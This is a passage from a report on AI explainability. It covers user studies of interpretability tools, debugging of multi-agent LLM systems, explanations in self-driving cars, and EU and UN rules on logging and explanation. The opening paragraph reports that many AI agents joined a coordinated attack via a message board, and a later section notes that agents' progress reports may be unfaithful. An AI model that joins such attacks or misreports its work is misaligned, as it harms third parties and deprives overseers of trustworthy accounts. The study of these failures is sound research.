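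The Hugging Face investigation has a similar gap. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that used the message board, which excludes most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Their data can show why agents on the board joined the attack, but not whether the others would have joined if they had found the board. According to the LessWrong version, one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. To learn what made such agents different, or how often labels change on safe journeys, developers would have to save a random sample of uneventful runs and examine them in the same detail as the failures.

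## Studies of engineers and users working with explanations

Even if developers saved and explained every run, people would still have to read the explanations and act on them. Researchers measure at least three outcomes, which are easy to confuse: whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them understand the system, and whether it leads to better decisions or repairs. A passenger might find a car's dashboard message reassuring but be unable to predict when the car will brake. Another might predict the car's behaviour well and still fail to take over in time. An engineer might strongly prefer one debugging tool to another but repair no more faults with it.

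### Data scientists who explained away the faults

Many of the practitioners interviewed for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) said aggregate statistics weren't enough to validate a model, so they needed interpretability tools as well. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether two widely used tools help. They gave 11 data scientists a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and built six common problems into the data and the questions. Five used SHAP to explain a set of decision trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so its charts show the model itself.

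Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any mention of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Ten of the 11 recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. On average, they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

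For one problem, Kaur and colleagues imitated a careless way of filling in missing values by changing the age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average in the data. The model learned to associate being 38 with a high income, and the charts showed a spike at that age. Four participants were suspicious. Another commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The explanation was faithful, because the model did associate that age with a high income, but this participant mistook an accurate picture of the model for evidence that the model was right.

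Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw scrambled charts that swapped the names of the most and least important inputs. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but they were about as willing to deploy it and no more likely to express suspicion. About two thirds of all participants rated the model ready for deployment, including most of those who saw scrambled charts. With only about 50 people in each of the four groups, the survey could have missed a moderate effect on willingness to deploy.

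### Looking for an unknown shortcut

The questions in that study pointed participants to each problem, but engineers often have to look for a fault without knowing what kind it is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained faulty image classifiers by marking the training images of one class with a signal, such as a text tag or stripes. When they added the signal to images of other classes, a faulty model switched its prediction to the marked class more than 85 per cent of the time.

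In their user study, 200 people judged models that recognise dog breeds. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and did not tell the other. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend a model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
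|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. This helped somewhat, but 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so participants became unsure rather than rejecting the model. Participants who saw influential training images gave sound and faulty models the same median rating. The median fell below the midpoint only when participants had a warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. An engineer can therefore use TCAV to confirm a suspicion, but not to discover a problem, such as a hospital tag, that they never thought to test for.

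Heat maps can also make engineers suspect that a sound model is flawed. Adebayo and colleagues took a sound model that classified dog breeds and compared its heat maps on tagged images with the map expected if the tag alone determined the prediction. The average similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81, depending on the method, and they treat anything above 0.75 as high. The heat maps highlighted the tag even though the model did not rely on it.

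Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so specialists might do better. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, using a new metric to argue that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. A metric can show that the explanations of sound and faulty models differ, but an engineer with only one model to inspect may not notice anything wrong.

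### Debugging groups of agents

Most of this research concerns single models. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) studied people working with a team of five language-model agents that search the web, read files, and write and run code. Its tool, AGDebugger, lets developers return to an earlier message, edit it and run the agents again from there, so they can easily test what would have happened if an agent had sent a different message.

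Six people at Microsoft with experience of language models had 15 minutes to diagnose each of two failed runs, one with the full tool and one with a version that had no resets and no overview of the attempts. They described the errors equally well with both versions, but five preferred the full tool. With the full tool, they spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading messages before they edited anything.

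Eight other people then tried to repair a failed run in 30 minutes, starting with a list of the errors that the first group had already found. Although they rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness, only two of them got the agents to produce the correct answer. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 65 per cent, and there was no comparison group without the tool. As with DoVer's repairs, some errors, such as the web agent's misreading of a table, may have been beyond the agents' abilities.

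A summary might help if reading takes most of the time. *DiLLS* (2026) asked 12 people who had developed multi-agent systems to diagnose failures, both from an ordinary chronological log and from a summary in three layers: the overall plan, the actions within it and the original log of each operation. The study counted the failures they identified and measured how far they agreed, but it had no verified diagnoses to check against and did not test any repairs. A better score could therefore mean that people found more real faults, or that the summary led them all to the same mistake. The summary also relies partly on the agents' own reports of their progress, which may be unfaithful. Developers can check these reports against the log, but this takes some of the time the summary was meant to save.

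*AgentStepper* (2026) uses a better design for separating understanding from repair, though it studies only single programming agents and tests whether participants can find bugs, not fix them. Its 12 participants used either a debugger or conventional tools. In one task, they answered 14 questions about a run in which an agent kept making the same edit. In two others, they looked for a bug in the program that controls the agent. These tasks require different skills, since a developer might describe an agent's behaviour correctly and still not know which part of the program caused it.

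### Transparent models and missed mistakes

Some users of an explanation have to decide case by case whether to trust the system. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on such decisions, with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Except for one unusual apartment, the predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

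People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, which suggests that they understood it better. In the first experiment, they also reported more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-feature black box. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

The formula added $350,000 to its predicted price for every bathroom. To test whether people would correct a serious mistake, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, whose price it greatly overestimated. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not, even though the number that caused the mistake was on their screen.

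The gain in understanding was much larger than the loss in error correction. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that seeing the two-feature formula explains 13 to 15 per cent of the variation in how well people predicted the model's output, while seeing a formula explains only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in how far they corrected its mistake. The loss in error correction appeared in three of the four experiments, but not in the one where participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

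In the fourth experiment, which tested a possible cause, some participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the prediction more, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference. This suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. The model also influenced people who could not see its formula. For another unusual apartment, people with no model made better estimates than people who had one, which is evidence that those with a model relied too much on its prediction.

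### Wrong explanations of correct driving

A passenger in a self-driving car has to judge both the driving and the messages that explain it. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) kept the driving the same and changed only the messages. They showed 232 people simulated driving scenes lasting 10 to 30 seconds. Each scene had three versions. If the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate message was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". A second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and a third gave both the wrong reason and the wrong action, such as merging right. Each person watched nine scenes, and the analysis covered 24 scenes in which the car drove safely and lawfully.

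| Average response | Accurate message | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Preferred relying on the car to taking control (%) | 37 | 24 | 16 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

A wrong reason alone made people a third less likely to prefer relying on the car. They also lost confidence in its driving ability, although the driving was identical. When the message described the wrong action, people lost more confidence if that action would have caused a crash. Their general trust in self-driving cars did not change measurably over the session, but they felt they understood the cars' decisions less well.

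Each participant saw every version of a scene, which may have drawn attention to the errors and made the effects larger than they would be on a real journey. Participants could not take control, so the study recorded what they said they would prefer. Preferences can be a poor guide to performance. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Koo and others in which drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason, but drove more safely when the messages also described the action.

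The participants may have been right to lose confidence. If separate software writes the messages, a wrong message is weak evidence about the driving. But in the Tempe crash, the car itself had labelled a pedestrian as a bicycle. A message reporting that label would have been wrong about the road but faithful to the system, and a passenger who trusted the car less after reading it would have been right. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the display could reassure passengers that the car drives well even when its explanation is wrong. They acknowledge that this could be misleading if the explanation and the driving depend on the same components.

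### How faithful explanations fail and unfaithful ones persuade

The researchers wrote all the messages in the driving study themselves, so a message counted as "accurate" if it matched the scene, whether or not it described the car's computation. An accurate message could therefore be unfaithful. Such a message would probably reassure passengers, but it could mislead them about when the car will brake next time.

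Passengers can at least see whether a pedestrian or a cyclist is crossing, but people often can't check explanations in specialised fields for themselves. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and others in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. Some of Kaur and colleagues' participants relied on a tool's reputation. One did not fully understand SHAP's values but accepted them because the tool was popular and, the participant assumed, its designers must have had a reason to show them. Others used the scrambled charts to build a sensible story about income. An unfaithful explanation is therefore most persuasive when it fits what readers already believe and they can't test it.

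A faithful explanation can fail because it is too technical. Few participants in Kaur and colleagues' study could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a tutorial. They read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's and found them less demanding, though the two tools explained different models. A faithful explanation can also be too long. The eight-feature formula in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study was complete and exact, but it contained more numbers than people could use. In the first two experiments, people who saw it predicted the model's output less accurately than any other group, including people who saw no formula.

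Shortening an explanation can leave out the cause of a failure, so designers also have to decide what to show first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's details until the user asks for them, warning about unusual cases, and having people make their own prediction first. The warning worked in their experiment, but the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A deployed system would need another model to find such cases, and that model would make mistakes. In the running example, a warning about the unknown object might help an engineer more than a longer list of everything the car detected.

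### More components to follow

None of these studies varied the number of components people had to follow, so they can't show how quickly explanations become harder to use as systems grow. The comparison between two and eight features varied only the inputs to a single formula. The AGDebugger study did involve several components, but all its participants worked with the same five agents. If reading time rose in proportion to the number of messages, a developer would need about half an hour to read a run with three times as many messages before trying a repair. Developers might instead skim a longer log, which would save time but could make them miss the cause of the failure.

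Researchers could test the effect of scale directly by giving engineers the same fault in systems of three, six and twelve components, with equally faithful explanations of each component. They would then record how long the engineers took, whether they named the right component and whether their repair worked. They would also have to vary log length separately, because a system with few components can produce a long log.

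### Short tasks and recruited participants

People who use a system for months may learn which explanations to distrust, or may stop reading them. Experiments that last an hour or less can't show which is more common. The samples are also narrow. The driving study recruited partly from a student pool, and its participants averaged 23.6 years old. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied laypeople, who had less to lose from a bad estimate than a real buyer would. The studies of agent debugging had 6 to 12 people per experiment, so they could reliably detect only large differences. Their participants also worked on agents that other people had built. A system's own developers know what each component is supposed to do, which should help them find faults, but they may be less willing to suspect their own design.

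## What laws and regulators require to be explained

A company can usually choose what to disclose about its AI systems unless a law requires more. European law now contains several duties to record or explain what AI systems do, and they differ in who owes what to whom. For systems with several components, it matters whether a duty covers the whole system or only a part, whether the law sets any test of faithfulness, and whether a company could comply by handing over a trace.

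### Logs and instructions under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern high-risk systems. Some of these have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring. Others are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that are covered by the laws listed in Annex I. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system, the bank is the deployer and the developer is the provider.

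The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires every high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime, so the provider has to build in logging. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the deployer to monitor it. The article doesn't specify these events for most systems, but systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, must record at least when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

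Even this list includes nothing that passes between components. If a face detector crops the wrong part of an image and a second component matches the crop to the wrong person, the log could meet the minimum without showing which component failed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems share the work. In shared work, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, as in Tempe, where the operator was not watching the road. These failures are a good reason to record more, but the paper's reading of the law is debatable, since only the rule for remote identification explicitly requires a record of the people involved.

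Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and logs. The instructions must describe any technical ability the system has to help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability may have nothing to describe.

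The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 12 and 13. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Neither article applies directly to the car in the running example, because the Act treats vehicle approval and civil aviation separately. The EU is to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors.

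### A refused phone contract

An older right to an explanation already applies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading judgment on what that phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

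A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told CK, which was that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In 2019 a court found this explanation insufficient. The company disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

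CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the score the company had disclosed to her indicated very good credit, even though the operator had turned her down as a credit risk. If the court was right about the facts, the company had explained a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

The court's expert proposed that the company disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. An expert could then test the formula's faithfulness by applying it to other people's data and checking whether it reproduced their scores.

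The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let her comment on the decision and contest it. A complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The company can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complicated. Printing all of a system's internal values would therefore not meet the legal requirement, and it would not be a useful explanation in practice either.

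The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant has 480 points and needs 500. The company could tell her that two more years at the same address would have added 25 points. This is a contrastive reason, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the input and rerunning the model. But the company chooses which changes to report. If a different postcode would have added 60 points, the company could truthfully report the effect of two more years at her address and still omit what she most needed to challenge.

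The Court made faithfulness a legal requirement when it required an account of what was "actually applied", but it set no test for it. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for CK to verify that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice did not adopt that standard or the expert's list. It held that if the Vienna court found a difference between the disclosed score and the actual assessment, the company would have to explain it. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could use this access to check the explanation, although the Court of Justice described their task as balancing interests.

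For a chain of models, the important part of the ruling is that people must be able to understand which of their data were used and "how they have been used" (the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). In the lending experiment by Chen and colleagues, an explanation of the bank's model alone showed only that the fraud and credit scores mattered. That explanation would probably not be enough if one lender owned all the models, because the applicant could not tell which facts about her had produced those scores. If each model belonged to a different company, it would be harder to determine which company had to explain what.

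### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the AI Act adds a second right, which lets a person ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision itself. The right covers decisions based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so Article 86 could apply where the GDPR right does not, such as when an employer rejects an applicant after reading an AI system's score.

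The new right to an explanation applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this condition and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit the right's practical effect. The right covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a deployer could arguably comply without explaining how any component worked.

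The start date of Article 86 is less clear than those of the other duties. Before the Omnibus, the EU AI Act set it at 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the logging and transparency duties, so their postponement does not clearly change its date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. In practice, people may be unable to rely on Article 86 until those rules apply.

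### Approving a car without explaining each decision

Vehicle and aviation regulators usually have to decide whether a system is safe enough before anyone uses it. For conventional software, they could rely on rules that people had written. The aviation standard DO-178C, for example, requires developers of the most critical software to show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome. For the car's planner, which brakes if an object is ahead and either its label is "person" or no car is close behind, four tests are enough:

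| Object ahead? | Labelled a person? | Car close behind? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | brake |
| no | yes | yes | drive on |
| yes | no | yes | drive on |
| yes | no | no | brake |

The first two rows show the effect of the object, the first and third show the effect of the label, and the last two show the effect of the car behind. A neural network has no such list of conditions to check. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020 and concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software existed. Explainability was one of six main research topics, which also included robustness and formal verification, but researchers mostly studied the six separately.

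By 2026, vehicle regulators had drafted rules for automated driving that depend little on explaining individual decisions. A United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July gave countries six months to object to a draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, on the approval of automated vehicles. The draft was still pending in late 2026, and it will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

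According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout a vehicle's life, show that the automated driving poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance on the road. The approach relies more on these measures and on a safety case than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It covers the driving system as a whole and does not explain individual failures, such as why a car did not brake on a particular occasion.

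The rules also require a data storage system. An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires a recorder for events such as switching the system on, asking the driver to take over and starting an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish who was in control, but not what the detector sent to the planner.

A proposal described in a GlobalAutoRegs entry would require the new recorder to store camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, this would have covered the time from the system's first label for the woman to the impact, assuming that the impact triggered the recording. But images show only what was on the road, not how the system classified it. The European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also submitted a proposal on "detected objects", listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD*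 (2026). Investigators can trace an error from perception to planning if a recorder stores each object's label and position as they change, and not just the final list.

The text may still change. GlobalAutoRegs reports that on 1 October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety organisation requested an amendment about warning users before the system switches itself off.

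### Different readers in aviation

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. It says the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context. EASA's 2024 concept paper separates explanations for people using a system during a flight from those for engineers, authorities and investigators before or after it.

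The difference matters because these readers have different amounts of time. If a system warns a pilot about an obstacle on the runway, the pilot has seconds to act and may need only the obstacle's position and the system's confidence. An investigator may have months and will want to know which sensor readings produced the warning, so the developers have to record those readings even though showing them to the pilot would only be a distraction. The conference paper doesn't include a test of whether either explanation is faithful.

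EASA's rules on AI are also unfinished. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intending them to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements in aviation. In June 2026 it released a new version of its concept paper for a 10-week consultation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA plans a second proposal to link the general framework to existing aviation rules. The concept papers are not legally binding, but they are a useful guide to the evidence EASA is likely to expect.

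### What the investigator of the crash could obtain

Suppose an investigator of the collision in the running example wants to know why the car did not brake for the pedestrian carrying packages. None of these texts is designed to provide the full answer:

| Text | Whole system or component? | Test of faithfulness? | Could a trace satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Whole system, with no general duty to log each component | No | Yes, if it records the relevant events |
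| AI Act, Article 13 | Output of the whole system | No | No, the deployer also needs instructions |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Whole procedure from personal data to result | Requires the procedure "actually applied", but sets no test | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | System's role in a decision | No | Probably not, since the explanation must be clear |
| Draft UN regulation | Whole driving system | No, though simulations must be credible | Only the duty to store data |
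| EASA's 2026 paper | AI-based system and its outputs | No | Perhaps for investigators, but not for pilots |

The vehicle rules would help most. If the recorder stored detected objects, the investigator would see that the detector had listed an unknown object and that another car was close behind. The investigator could not tell from the record whether the planner would have braked for a person, because testing that requires a working copy of the software as well as the data. A regulation that requires only storage therefore preserves evidence for an explanation but doesn't ensure that investigators can test it.

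The pedestrian would have less to rely on. The car's decision affected her seriously, but it is doubtful whether the GDPR right covers it, because the system treated her as an obstacle and did not evaluate personal information about her. Article 86 would not help her because Annex III does not list self-driving cars. Her claim would depend on accident investigators, product safety rules and the courts. The car's owner could have a stronger right to an explanation than she does. If an insurer's software later refused the owner a policy because of the crash, the owner could probably demand an explanation under *Dun & Bradstreet*.

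### Explanations or testing

Supporters of a right to explanation argue that people can't challenge a decision they don't understand. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, adds in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that opaque systems prevent consumers from contesting discrimination or errors, and that companies may use these systems without adequate scrutiny. The Court of Justice relied on a similar argument. Average accuracy is of little use to someone like CK, who needs to know whether the company made a mistake about her.

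Critics answer that an explanation can satisfy its reader and still be wrong. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify individual medical decisions, and that thorough validation of a system's performance would achieve what people want from explanations more directly. The mathematical and experimental evidence on post-hoc methods supports their concern. A legal duty to explain could even encourage companies to produce explanations that only sound reasonable, since most readers cannot check them. Testing avoids this problem because it observes behavior directly, such as whether a car stops for a pedestrian, and it works equally well on a pipeline and on a jointly trained system.

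But testing finds only the failures that the tests include. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 10,000 scenes. A regulator who tests 1,000 scenes chosen at random has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it, since

$$0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.90.$$

Testers need about 30,000 scenes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault once. But someone who knew that Uber's software discarded an object's past positions whenever its label changed could have designed a test for that fault directly. An explanation of the design can therefore make testing much more efficient, and testers can use the results to check the explanation.

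Records and audits also have limits. A manufacturer's log omits whatever its engineers did not think to record, and an auditor with access only to documents may confirm only that the company followed its own procedures. EASA suggests that authorities work out in advance what expertise, audit access and test evidence they need, and which claims require independent assessment.

Whether tests or explanations are more useful depends on the decision. Regulators approving a car should rely mainly on tests and monitoring, because these measure safety directly and don't depend on anyone's account of the software. A person who has been refused credit can't run thousands of tests and needs an explanation, but an authority could run a few tests for her by changing the inputs the company named in its explanation. EASA applies a similar principle to software tools, which may not need formal approval if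 someone fully and independently verifies their output.

The draft UN rules require manufacturers who use simulations as evidence to show that their virtual tests are credible. Regulators could treat explanations in a safety case the same way. For example, a manufacturer that attributes a failure to one component would have to support the claim with an intervention on that component.
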